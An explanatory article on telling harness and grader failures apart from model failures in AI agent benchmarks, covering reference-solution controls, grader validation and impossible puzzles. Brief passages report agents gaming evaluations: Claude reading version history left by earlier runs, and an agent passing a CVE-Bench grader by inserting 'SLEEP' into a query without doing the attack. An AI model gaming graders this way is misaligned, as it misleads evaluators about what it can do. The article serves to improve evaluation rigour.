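# Positive controls and grader validation in AI agent evaluations: telling harness failures from model failures

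## What a failed agent run can mean

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, browse websites or query a database. Developers and outside evaluators measure what agents can do by setting them tasks and checking the results, usually automatically. A collection of such tasks is a benchmark, and its headline number is normally the share of tasks that the agent passed. A high score suggests that the model can do this kind of work. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that it can't, because an attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

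### One run through the pipeline

Even a trivial task can show where those reasons arise. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs done at a computer's command line, includes a task named "hello-world". *Terminal-Bench Task Design* reproduces its full instruction, which is to create a file called /app/hello.txt and write "Hello, world!" to it. The task file lists an estimated one minute of work for an expert and a limit of 900 seconds for the agent. Suppose a strong model attempts this task and the results table shows a 0.

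Before the model receives anything, a program called the evaluation harness builds the environment. The environment here is a container, an isolated system whose contents the task's author has specified. A task consists of an instruction, an environment and a criterion for success. A run is one attempt at a task, also called a trial, episode or rollout.

A second program, the agent harness, then turns the instruction into a prompt, adds a description of the available tools and sends everything to the model. The model replies with text. If the text contains a command in the expected format, the agent harness runs it inside the container and sends back the output. This repeats until the model stops issuing commands or the run reaches a limit. The transcript is the record of these exchanges.

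A run's final state is what it leaves behind in the container, which can differ from what the model reports. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, when the database may or may not contain a reservation. In the hello-world run, the model might report success after writing the file to the wrong directory.

The grader determines whether the run passed. Some graders are test scripts, some compare a database with its expected contents, and some are language models applying written criteria. The grader for hello-world is a short set of Python tests. Harbor, a framework that now distributes Terminal-Bench, includes a sample grading script of this type in its *Task Structure* documentation. The script runs the tests and writes 1 to a reward file if the test command exits without an error, and 0 otherwise. The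 evaluation harness reads that file, stores the number and averages it with the other results.

The sample script writes a 0 when the file is missing or the greeting is misspelt. It also writes a 0 when the test program crashes or the network fails while the script is fetching the test software, so the 0 in the results table could have any of these causes.

### Two programs called "harness"

In this field, "harness" can mean either an agent harness or an evaluation harness, and writers often don't say which they mean. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them most simply by what they wrap: an agent harness wraps a model to make an agent, which an evaluation harness wraps in turn. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is an agent harness with a Claude model inside it. Many writers call this kind of harness a scaffold. The program that runs agents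 against SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bug reports, is an evaluation harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word from horse tack to software test harnesses, then to evaluation harnesses, and only recently to agent harnesses. It defines an agent harness by four components: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of the text the model is given; and controls, such as limits and checks, that don't depend on the model following instructions.

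Macedo also separates the two by timing, with the agent harness acting during the run and the evaluation harness afterwards. This is slightly too simple, because the evaluation harness also builds the container and starts the run, so it can spoil a run well before grading begins.

A fault in the evaluation harness is not evidence about the agent. A fault in the agent harness is a defect in the agent as a product, but it may not be evidence about the model. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that the same score supports different claims depending on whether the evaluator set out to compare models or complete agents.

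### From "failed" to "cannot do it"

Inferring from the stored 0 that the model cannot create a text file requires at least four assumptions. Each has been false in some case, or easily could be.

1. *The agent could have solved the task with what it had.* Anthropic describes a fault that came to light in an audit of Terminal-Bench: a task asks for a script without naming a file path, while the tests look for the script at one particular path.
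2. *The harness let the model act.* A provider's content filter can reject a request before the model has produced a word, and a score based only on final answers records a failed task, as Zhu, Sun and colleagues note.
3. *The grader ran.* Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found an agent that often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered grading, and the leaderboard stored those runs as failures.
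4. *The grader was right.* On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results, the grader penalised the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

The second premise has to cover the tools as well as the agent harness. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of the code behind benchmark tools, lists an AgentDojo banking function that edits scheduled payments. The function ignores a request to switch off a recurring payment but still returns a message saying it made the update, so an agent that called it correctly would have no reason to try again.

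The premises can also fail together. The CORE-Bench example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found the rigid number matching, along with ambiguous instructions and tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive agent harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic reports only the total, so we don't know how much each change contributed. Some faults are also hard to assign to a single premise. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, had several tasks that told agents to reach a stated score but required them to exceed it, which put models that followed the instruction at a disadvantage to models that ignored it. The fault could be in either the instruction or the grader.

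Even after every fault in the harness is repaired, an agent can still fail a task by chance. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran one unchanged coding agent, built on a small model, eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks every time, 35 only some of the time, and 83 never. A single failed run on one of those 35 would have been poor evidence that the agent couldn't do the task. A failed run counts against a model only to the extent that a capable model would probably have passed.

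### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a sound test. *Task validity* holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* holds when a positive grading result truly indicates that the agent succeeded at the task. If C stands for having the capability, S for succeeding at the task and R for a positive result, the conditions are C ⇔ S and S ⇔ R. Each equivalence consists of two implications that can fail separately.

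| Implication | Condition | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| C ⇒ S | Task validity | A capable agent cannot succeed (a broken task) |
| S ⇒ C | Task validity | An agent succeeds without the capability (a shortcut) |
| S ⇒ R | Outcome validity | The grader fails a correct solution (a false rejection) |
| R ⇒ S | Outcome validity | The grader passes a wrong or empty solution (a false acceptance) |

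Inferring inability from a failure assumes that a capable agent would succeed (C ⇒ S) and that a success would produce a positive result (S ⇒ R). Inferring ability from a pass instead assumes the converses, S ⇒ C and R ⇒ S. A benchmark can therefore be decent evidence of one and worthless as evidence of the other. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that does nothing passes the tasks that are impossible by design. This weakens passes on those tasks as evidence of ability but doesn't affect how failures should be interpreted.

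The first two premises in the list above fall under C ⇒ S, and the last two under S ⇒ R. The third doesn't fit neatly under either, because the checklist by Zhu, Jin and colleagues covers the design of benchmarks, and software can fail to apply even a flawless grading rule to a particular run. Liu points out that the published scores on a public leaderboard could be wrong even if the benchmark satisfies the checklist.

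### Why question answering is less exposed

All of this applies in principle to any test of a language model, but agent tests can go wrong in many more places. In a question-answering benchmark, the model produces a string and one function compares it with a reference answer. Liu observes that this comparison rarely depends on anything the model did beforehand.

In an interactive test, whether a run is graded at all can depend on the agent's behaviour. Liu's example is the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent changes reservations for a customer simulated by a second language model. The benchmark grades a run only once the conversation has formally ended, which requires either a call to a particular tool, such as the one that hands the customer to a human, or a stop signal from the simulated customer. One general-purpose agent tended to send a closing message and exit. The simulated customer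 usually did not reply with the stop signal, and without it the benchmark did not compare the database with its expected contents. The benchmark graded 51% of that agent's runs, compared with 98% for an agent harness written for the benchmark.

The environment also changes while the agent works. Each command alters the files, packages or records that the next command will meet, so a small early difference can change the rest of the run. Harbor copies the tests into the environment and runs them there, so in a task that keeps a single container, the grader may depend on software that the agent has upgraded or deleted. Files and other state can also carry over from one run to the next. Anthropic warns that leftover files or exhausted memory can make several runs fail together, but it also reports that in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left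 by earlier runs. Where a task uses live websites, those sites can change too. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, whose graders had stopped working because the sites had changed their layout.

### Controls, and how far the analogy goes

Laboratories face a similar problem whenever a test comes back negative, and they use controls to deal with it. A PCR test for the coronavirus copies genetic material over repeated cycles, and a fluorescent signal crosses a threshold if viral sequences are present. The instructions for the US public health agency's own version of the test (CDC, 2023) require laboratories to run two controls alongside the patients' samples: plain water, which must give no signal, and synthetic RNA, which must give one within 40 cycles. If either control fails, the laboratory has to discard the whole batch and repeat it. When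 the synthetic RNA, the positive control, reads negative, the test may be unable to detect the virus at all, so the other negatives in the batch are not evidence that the virus is absent.

The CDC's test looks for the virus and for a human gene that should be present in any properly taken swab. If neither appears, the result is "invalid", and the laboratory must not report it as negative. If the virus appears without the human gene, the result is still positive. Only a negative result therefore requires the human gene as evidence that the procedure worked on that sample. Agent benchmarks that store only 1 or 0 cannot record a run as invalid, so invalid runs are counted as failures.

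In agent evaluations, a positive control is a run known to deserve a pass, usually one that submits the reference solution written by the task's author. A negative control is a run known to deserve a fail, such as an empty submission. *EvoX* (2026) describes a system that runs both controls, called "Oracle" and "No-op", before admitting a task to a comparison. Nguyen ran both on 653 coding tasks and kept the 579 that loaded properly, passed with the reference solution and failed with an empty submission.

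The 74 discarded tasks show one limit of the analogy with the CDC's positive control. That control is a standard material, and one good reading validates a whole batch of samples. Agent tests have no standard sample. Every task has its own environment and usually its own tests, so a control that passes on hello-world validates only that task. A reference solution is also only one of many correct answers, and a grader that accepts it may reject the others. Its author also knew things the agent does not, so the reference solution writes to the right place even when the instruction omits the file path.

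The control also skips the steps that prompt the model and interpret its replies, because Harbor runs a reference solution by copying it into the container and executing it there. In an early version of Nguyen's setup, a naming accident made the agent framework mislabel tool call results in the text it sent to the model. Runs still finished and received scores. The number of tasks solved, out of 24, looked much the same as on the competition's own platform, so the error may have done little harm. But the reference solution and the empty submission would have received their expected scores even if the error had done serious harm, since neither passes through the model.

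## Showing that a task can be solved

Blaming a model for failing a task makes sense only if passing was possible. Benchmark authors usually check this with the two controls that involve no model, the reference solution and the empty submission.

### The control pair, step by step

The procedure is short.

1. Build the task's environment from its files, just as for an agent, and confirm that it starts.
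2. Apply the reference solution. In a bug-fixing benchmark this is a patch to the code. In Terminal-Bench it is a script that runs inside the container.
3. Run the grader and require a pass.
4. Throw the environment away, build a new one from the same files, change nothing in it, run the grader and require a fail.

Step 4 needs a new environment because anything left over from the reference solution could make the "untouched" state pass. The two verdicts can combine in four ways.

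| Reference solution | Untouched start | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | The grader can tell this one solution from no work at all |
| Fail | Fail | The solution, the environment or the tests are broken, so an agent's failure is not evidence about the agent |
| Pass | Pass | The tests do not check the requested work, so an agent's pass is not evidence either |
| Fail | Pass | The tests miss the requested work, and the solution breaks something that they do check |

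Nguyen started with a pool of 653 coding tasks and released the results of all 2,494 control runs. Of the 653 tasks, 73 did not load. On the other 580, the reference patch passed every time and the empty patch passed once. Nguyen removed the task the empty patch passed, since an agent could have passed it by doing nothing, which left 579 usable tasks.

Nguyen then repeated the controls as the test software changed. The final version, which isolates each job in a container, gave the expected verdicts on all 481 tasks used in the later experiments. Notebooks hosted on the competition's platform also gave the expected verdicts, on 107 tasks with the reference patch and 209 with the empty patch. No verdict changed across the 1,016 task-control pairs that ran on more than one machine or software version. This is good evidence that grading on these tasks does not depend on where the grader runs.

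The controls do not test the conditions under which the agent works. Nguyen points out that they would not detect, for instance, a different version of Python in the agent's shell. Checking those conditions required running the agent itself. On one list of 24 tasks, the agent solved 4 in each of two runs on the competition's platform and between 2 and 5 in each run on the local workstation. With so few tasks, these results rule out only a large difference between the two environments.

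Requiring the unchanged starting project to fail is also a weak check on its own, because a project that doesn't compile will fail any test. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem in its 110 programming tasks, which use nine existing projects for Unreal Engine 5, a widely used game engine. For each task, the researchers deleted a working feature from a project and described the missing behaviour. They then checked that the task's files loaded, that the project built before anyone changed it, that the reference solution passed every test, and that the unchanged project failed specifically on the deleted behaviours. Failures caused only by a bad configuration or an unrelated defect in the project did not count.

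These checks caught faults in the benchmark. Before finalizing the tests, La and colleagues corrected some that the reference solution failed and others that were too strict towards valid implementations. They also edited one reference solution. They then graded every reference solution twice, and all 220 gradings ended in a pass. This took 222 attempts because one test that is sensitive to machine load failed on two first attempts and passed when they re-ran it on an idle machine. A correct agent submission could have failed the same way, so they regraded all 1,210 agent submissions on fresh machines. No verdict changed, so the problem probably didn't affect the published scores.

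### A puzzle with no solution

Nobody can write a reference solution for an impossible task, so requiring one as a positive control immediately reveals the problem. A widely reported Apple study evidently lacked this check for one of its puzzles.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four kinds of puzzle to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The models had no tools. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents (talent agents, not software) have to cross a river in a boat with *k* seats. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The model had to list the boat trips, and a simulator checked each one. The boat had two seats when there were two or three pairs and three seats when there were more. The researchers reported that accuracy collapsed as the puzzles grew.

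Six or more actor-agent pairs can't cross with a three-seat boat. The proof uses an older puzzle, missionaries and cannibals, in which the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries wherever there are missionaries. If a riverbank holds at least one agent, every actor on that bank must have their own agent there, so the actors do not outnumber the agents. The same holds in the boat. Any solution to the actors' puzzle would therefore also solve missionaries and cannibals, with the agents as missionaries and the actors as cannibals. *River Crossing Problems* (2018) proves that missionaries and cannibals has no solution for six or more of each with a three-seat boat. The limit already appears in a list of variants that McCarthy drew up in 1998, reproduced in *LLM+AL* (2025), in which five of each can cross with three seats but six cannot.

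*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) gives the general rule for the actors' puzzle. With *n* pairs and a boat that holds *k* people, the puzzle has a solution if *k* ≥ 4, and otherwise only if *n* ≤ 2*k* − 1. Apple's puzzles with two to five pairs satisfy the rule, and all the larger ones break it. No output could have passed the larger ones, because the simulator accepted only a legal series of trips that brought everyone across. Even a model that correctly replied that no such series exists would have failed.

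A simple program could easily have checked whether the puzzle had a solution. With six pairs, there are twelve people and a boat, each on one of two banks, so there are at most 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 arrangements to search. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which reuses the puzzle, first established which combinations have a solution and chose its boat sizes to match.

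Apple's researchers answered their critics in a revised version of the paper. They wrote that with six or more pairs the puzzle needs a four-seat boat, which changes its structure and makes it less suitable for testing planning, so they had narrowed the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They did not say outright that the puzzles they dropped had no solution. They argued that their main claim still holds because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 trips.

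Three pairs with two seats is a solvable puzzle, so failures on it are evidence about the models that failed, but it is less clear how far that evidence generalizes. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Apple study had not tested, only on solvable versions, ten times each. It had little trouble with two seats, or with four seats and as many as 100 pairs, and did worst with three seats and four or five pairs. So it shared the difficulty that Apple found at four and five pairs, but not the failure at three. With four seats, the success rate did not fall consistently as the number of pairs rose, so the success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. This supports Apple's remark that a fourth seat makes a different puzzle, but it also means that the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

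### What a passing reference solution leaves open

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task, saying that this proves the task is solvable and shows that the graders are set up correctly. A single passing run shows only that the grader accepts at least one final state and that someone with the author's knowledge and access can produce it. To count a failure against an agent, an evaluator needs to know that a capable agent could have reached a correct state from the instruction and the environment, and that the grader would have accepted any correct state it reached.

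Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, describes several ways these can differ. The guide is based on Bercovich's experience contributing and reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench. It contains personal opinions rather than the benchmark's official rules, but its examples are concrete.

The crudest kind of inadequate reference solution hard-codes the answer. Suppose the task is to find out why a server is malfunctioning. The task's author broke the server, so the reference script can apply the fix without looking for the fault. The script passes, but this doesn't show whether the environment contains enough clues to find the fault. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives the example of an encryption task whose solution already contains the key.

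A subtler version is a solution that looks like honest work but relies on something only the author knows. One of Bercovich's examples is a task about cleaning up invoices with misspelt names, where the author's script matches names by counting how many letters differ. The script succeeds because the author also invented the misspellings, and they could just as easily have invented some that this method misses.

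The reference solution may also rely on access that the agent doesn't have. Terminal-Bench allows agents to run either as the system's administrator or as an ordinary user. If a reference script ran with administrator rights on a task that gives the agent fewer, the control would pass using steps that the agent is not allowed to take. The difference is milder in GameEngineBench. Its reference solutions derive from features in working games, whose developers could presumably start the game and see what happened. The agents could compile their code but were instructed not to run the editor or the automated tests. La and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure what agents can implement with feedback only from the compiler.

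Finally, the tests may fit the reference solution too closely. Bercovich has seen tests that check for a specific software library the task never asked for. Another task required file permissions that controlled which users could perform which operations. One group of its tests tried the operations and checked who succeeded. A second group inspected the permission settings directly, and might have rejected different settings that worked just as well. Bercovich attributes such tests to authors who write the grader from their own solution instead of from the instruction. A positive control will rarely catch this fault, because the reference solution passes tests that were written to match it.

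To avoid hard-coded answers and hidden knowledge, Bercovich recommends that the reference solution work the way an agent would have to. On a diagnostic task, the script should run the commands that reveal the problem before repairing it. More generally, the task author should be able to give a complete path from the instruction to the accepted answer, with every step at the level of detail that people in the field expect. This makes the control more informative because every fact the solution uses must come from somewhere the agent can also look, but it doesn't address tests that reject other correct answers.

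### Instructions that disagree with the tests

A task with faulty instructions can pass both controls too. One Terminal-Bench task asked for a script without saying where to put it. The task author's solution writes the script to the path that the tests inspect, so it passes. An untouched container has no script at that path, so it fails the tests, as the negative control requires. An agent that writes a correct script somewhere else scores 0, and will probably score 0 again on the next attempt.

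The author can repair this by naming the path in the instruction or by letting the tests find the script wherever it is. Anthropic's rule is that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. Bercovich accepts either repair but considers tightening the instruction simpler, because graders are the hard part of a task to get right.

The threshold fault that Anthropic reports in METR's tasks is harder to detect. The instruction asked for a score of *t*, but the grader passed only scores greater than *t*. A reference solution that scored well above *t* would satisfy both conditions, and an empty submission would presumably satisfy neither, so the two standard controls would give the expected results. A third control, a submission that scores exactly *t*, would reveal the mismatch.

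This fault also lowers some models' scores more than others. According to Anthropic, it penalised models that worked to the stated target, including Claude, while models that ignored the target did better. The affected tasks partly measured whether a model stops once it reaches the stated target, so a comparison could rank two models in the wrong order.

METR's figures suggest that flawed tasks were not rare in its collection. In January 2026, METR (2026) announced a revision of its 170 existing tasks. It removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 more, together nearly a third, and adjusted only the estimated human time on another 13. The usual reasons were a confusing description, a scoring error, or an easy way to get a high score without doing the work. METR's summary does not give a count for each reason. Only some of these faults would have made a task unfairly hard, and an easy way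 to cheat would have made it easier.

### Solutions by people and agents who did not write the task

Someone who tries the task with only the instruction and the agent's environment will notice a missing path almost immediately. Anthropic advises that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed, and should be able to pass the task themselves.

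Bercovich sets a stricter standard. Two experts each write a grader from the task description, and the task is well specified if any solution that passes one grader would also pass the other. In the case of the missing path, experts who judge a finished attempt using the existing tests may well agree that it failed, because the script isn't at the location the tests check. But if they had to write their own tests from the instruction, they would have no reason to pick the same location.

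La and colleagues report that two game developers reviewed 195 of the agents' submissions against the task descriptions. Both developers judged 30 of these and agreed on 27. The three disagreements came from ambiguous descriptions and uncertainty about how to interpret the behaviour, and the developers settled them by discussion. They ultimately upheld the automatic verdict in every case. That is reassuring, but 3 disagreements in 30 would be unsurprising if the true disagreement rate were anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Judging someone else's attempt is also a weaker test of a task than solving it.

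Bercovich says that an earlier generation of Terminal-Bench assigned reviewers at random, and that these reviewers were good at fixing a task's details but could not always tell whether the underlying idea was sound. Bercovich now wants a reviewer who could solve the task and has also written a task. Domain expertise alone isn't enough, because an expert may not anticipate the different legitimate ways an agent could reach the answer.

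Other agents can provide independent solutions more cheaply than people. If any agent legitimately passes with the same instruction and tools, the task can be solved with them, which a reference solution cannot show. In Nguyen's data, a larger and a smaller model from the same family had 26 tasks in common. The larger model solved 11 of them at least once, and the smaller one solved 5, all among those 11. The smaller model's failures on the other six can't be due to an impossible task or a grader that accepts only the author's patch. However, the two models ran on different machines and with different agent setups, so the difference may not be due to the models themselves.

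In GameEngineBench, 67 of the 110 tasks were solved by at least one of eleven combinations of model and agent harness. Sixteen of those were solved by only one combination, so each has a single independent solution. The evidence that the other 43 tasks can be solved comes from their reference solutions and from a manual review of every task by two experts. Anthropic considers a task that agents fail in every one of many attempts more likely to be broken than too hard, but these 43 tasks had only eleven attempts each, one per combination, which is much weaker evidence of a fault.

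One of the 43 tasks, which asks the agent to fill a grid with pieces of a game map so that all players see the same result, is an example of how to look further. All eleven submissions compiled but failed the only test. In ten of them, the server and a player's machine ended up with different layouts. Bercovich lists agents converging on the same wrong result as a reason for suspicion, since a hidden assumption in the tests would produce this pattern. Here, though, the instruction says that the maps must be identical, so the shared failure looks more like the result of a difficult requirement than a hidden one.

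When every agent fails a task, an evaluator can replay one of the failed attempts to find out why. Bercovich converts the agent's log into an alternative solution script and steps through it. An evaluator can do this by copying the agent's commands into a script, running it in a fresh container, and then running the tests to see which check fails. The evaluator can also change one thing at a time. If the attempt passes once a file is moved to another directory, the agent had done the work and failed only because of the file's location. The failure was probably fair if the program gives wrong results in any location.

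Bercovich suggests temporarily making the task's instruction too specific, by naming the method and adding hints, and then running an agent again. If the agent now passes, the grader accepts at least one solution that the author didn't write, and the difficulty lay in choosing the approach. If the agent still fails, the author should examine the grader more closely. After any repair, the author should rerun the reference solution, because a fix can make a task impossible.

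### Human baselines

Some evaluators pay people to attempt the tasks, mainly to learn how long the work takes. METR does this on a large scale because its measure of agents depends on how long people take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people generally receive the same instructions and resources as the agents. If a person succeeds under those conditions, evaluators have an independent solution, which a reference solution does not give them.

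A human time listed beside a task doesn't always come from such an attempt. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. An expert who estimates four hours believes the task can be solved, but the estimate doesn't show that anyone has solved it.

Even a real success can mislead if the person had something the agent lacks. METR's 2024 guidelines on drawing out a model's full ability list several ways this can happen. People may unknowingly use background information that narrows down the possible solutions and that the agent can't reach. An online service may let a person through but block the agent as a bot. Something in the task may expire while the agent waits for a busy model to respond. Or a free library or online service that existed when the person did the task may since have disappeared. In that last case, the old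 success is no longer evidence about the task as it stands today, but a new run of the reference solution would be.

In its guidelines, METR classes all of these as bugs in the task or the infrastructure, and advises evaluators to fix them and rerun the agent, or else count the run as a success. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation. This advice still seems hard to dispute, because these obstacles are unrelated to the model's abilities.

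Human baselines can also make a task look harder than it is. METR notes that its human testers have much less context for a task than a professional who does similar work every day, and that their times therefore probably overstate how long an expert would need. For the same reason, a task that human testers fail is not necessarily broken, because they may have lacked context that a specialist would have and that a model might have picked up in training.

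### Unstated conventions

Much of this is arguably too lenient towards the agents. People who give instructions at work leave a lot out, and a competent colleague fills the gaps. An agent that needs every convention in writing is less useful than one that doesn't, but a benchmark with every convention written down won't measure that difference.

Bercovich accepts part of this argument, saying that instructions should be short and in the language a practitioner would use, and that an author may assume whatever an experienced engineer would understand. Bercovich's example of excessive caution is a language model that reviewed a task and objected because a test assumed, without the instruction saying so, that a person is shorter than three metres. But Bercovich also warns that when an instruction allows several reasonable approaches and the grader accepts only one, agents fail for guessing the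 wrong convention.

Reviews of specialised tasks often stall when the reviewer calls the task underspecified and the task's author replies that the missing detail is standard in the field. Bercovich proposes two ways to settle this. The author can cite an authoritative source for the convention, as a Wikipedia editor would have to, or add the disputed detail to the instruction and run the agents again. If a very hard task then becomes very easy, it was testing a one-sentence fact that the agent didn't know, and Bercovich considers it a weak task regardless of who was right about the convention.

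That last judgement depends on what the benchmark is for. Under METR's guidelines, a model's failure is real if it lacks expertise in a technical subject or a key fact specific to one task. A model that doesn't know a standard accounting rule lacks something an accountant has. Under the same guidelines, it is a bug if an agent gets a low score for reasonably interpreting an ambiguous instruction. These positions are consistent if we distinguish facts from arbitrary choices. An agent can know or look up an accounting rule, but it can only guess which of several equally good directories the task's author had in mind, unless something in the environment points to one.

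So the argument from professional skill holds where competent practitioners, given the same instruction, would independently do the same thing. Independent human solutions can test this. If five accountants all apply the rule without a prompt, the task's author may leave it out of the instruction. If practitioners would do different things, a pass is partly luck. This applies to the Terminal-Bench script unless its environment contained some hint about the path. In that case, a failure for putting the script in the wrong place is not evidence that the agent couldn't write it.

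## Testing the grader on runs whose answer is known

A grader has two error rates, the share of correct solutions it rejects and the share of wrong or empty ones it accepts. To attribute a failure to the model, an evaluator mainly needs the false rejection rate to be low. Measuring only that rate isn't enough, though, because a grader that passes everything has a false rejection rate of zero. The two error rates and the agents' true success rate together determine the score a benchmark reports.

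Evaluators can't measure either rate from ordinary results, because the grader's verdict is usually the only evidence of whether a run succeeded. They need runs whose correct verdict they know in some other way. The usual two are the reference solution and the empty submission, but these are also the easiest for a grader to judge correctly.

| Known case | Right verdict | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
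| Reference solution | Pass | Rejecting even the solution the author had in mind |
| Correct solution written differently | Pass | Rejecting work that doesn't resemble the author's |
| Empty run | Fail, on most tasks | Accepting no work |
| Run that only claims success | Fail | Accepting a report in place of the work |
| Deliberately faulty solution (a mutant) | Fail | Accepting work that is nearly right |

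### Correct solutions that look different

The most useful of these cases for interpreting failures is a correct solution that differs from the reference solution. SWE-bench's tests, for example, have rejected working code, and running them on the reference solution could not have revealed the problem. The same problem arises throughout the 1,301 tasks in *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which use professional engineering software, because a design brief rarely has a single right answer. Its graders reopen the submitted files and check properties such as dimensions and connections. The researchers tested these graders on the reference solutions, other valid solutions and submissions with deliberate flaws.

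A program can generate variants of a correct answer that differ only in form. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes such a test for graders of scientific tasks. The graders still accepted a three-dimensional model after the researchers listed its facets in a different order or moved the whole object. They accepted numerical changes of up to 0.99 times the allowed tolerance, rejected changes from 1.01 times upwards, and rejected all 28,808 wrong outputs. This is strong evidence that the graders apply their rules as intended, but not that the tolerances are fair, because a grader with an unreachable threshold would reject good work just as consistently.

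Graders sometimes set thresholds that no run can reach. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to revive scientific software that no longer runs and to rebuild engineering programs from their specifications. While building and auditing the benchmark, they logged 28 defects in their own graders, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. They had initially blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases. These counts are not error rates, but they suggest checking the grader first when a failure is surprising.

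Two of the checks they recommend address false rejections. One is to run the method the specification prescribes and see whether it can reach the grader's threshold. The other, which Bercovich also advises, is to suspect the grader when independent submissions agree with each other but not with it. Both can expose an error that the grader shares with its reference solution, which running the reference solution would miss.

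A validation cannot detect false rejections if it first discards the runs that the grader rejects. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, started with 369 recordings of people doing the tasks. The researchers dropped 67 because the site or task had since changed, and another 119 because the current grader rejected them. The grader therefore passed all of the remaining 183. Some of the 119 had good reasons for exclusion, such as a recorder that missed the submission of a form, but the perfect score does not measure how often the grader rejects correct work. A human audit of the agents' runs is more informative. It sampled 30 of the 2,256 runs that both coded checks and a judging model had failed, and upheld the verdict in 27, so two graders that agree can apparently still reject the same correct run.

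### Runs that do nothing

Some τ-bench tasks are impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. These tasks make up 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues point out that a do-nothing agent therefore scores higher on the airline tasks than an agent built on GPT-4o, which scores 35%.

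A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does an agent that does nothing, so the task can't distinguish between them. A task author could fix this by also checking for something that only a competent refusal would produce, such as a message telling the customer which rule applies. Otherwise, evaluators can at least publish the do-nothing score next to the others as a baseline.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested the same grader separately, without running a model, by feeding old recorded runs back through τ-bench's scoring function. An empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks. A successful run scored 1, but the same run scored 0 when the researchers changed the content of one database write. A run with a wrong answer in its text also scored 0. So on tasks that require the agent to do something, the score does depend on what the agent did.

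Judging models can also accept empty answers. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that the judging model in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, accepted an empty reply where the expected answer was "N/A". *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) had a small judging model compare constructed answers to mathematics and science questions with the official ones. The model made only three errors, all by accepting empty answers, two out of 30 on one set of problems and one out of 30 on another. The researchers' software marks empty answers as wrong anyway, which is a simple and reliable fix.

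### Tests that pass because nothing happened

A test that requires an event not to occur can pass because the software under test is broken. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a benchmark where models write a complete agent harness. A script tests the finished harness by standing in for a language model and sending it a fixed series of replies.

One test checks that the harness keeps its file-reading tool inside a designated workspace. The script asks the tool to open a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another file) whose target is outside the workspace. The test passes if the target's contents never appear in what the harness sends to the model. A harness therefore also passes if its reading tool can't read anything, which Ge and colleagues call a vacuous pass.

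Their remedy is to repeat the scenario with a small change, so that something visible has to happen. They use three kinds of these positive controls:

- *Channel.* The tool reads an ordinary file, and the contents must reach the model. If they don't, their absence in the main test means nothing.
- *Same form.* The harness opens the same link through its command-line tool, which the rule doesn't restrict. If the outside file is unreadable even this way, the main test never posed a real temptation to block.
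- *Reverse.* The reading tool opens a link that points inside the workspace, and this must work. A harness that refuses every link fails here.

If a control fails, the benchmark counts the main test as failed even if it passed. Of the 328 tests, 130 have at least one control, and the controls earn no points.

These controls work like the human gene in the CDC's coronavirus test, but the consequence of a missing control is different. The CDC treats a negative result as invalid if the gene isn't detected, while Doc2Harness treats a pass without its control as a failure. Counting it as a failure is reasonable there because the model wrote the broken reading tool. If the evaluator had supplied the tool, the same rule would count the evaluator's mistake as the model's failure.

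### False claims and deliberate faults

A run in which the agent only claims success is a harder test than an empty run because it contains something the grader could mistake for success. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, includes an attack in which the attacker makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. Zhu, Jin and colleagues report that this inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

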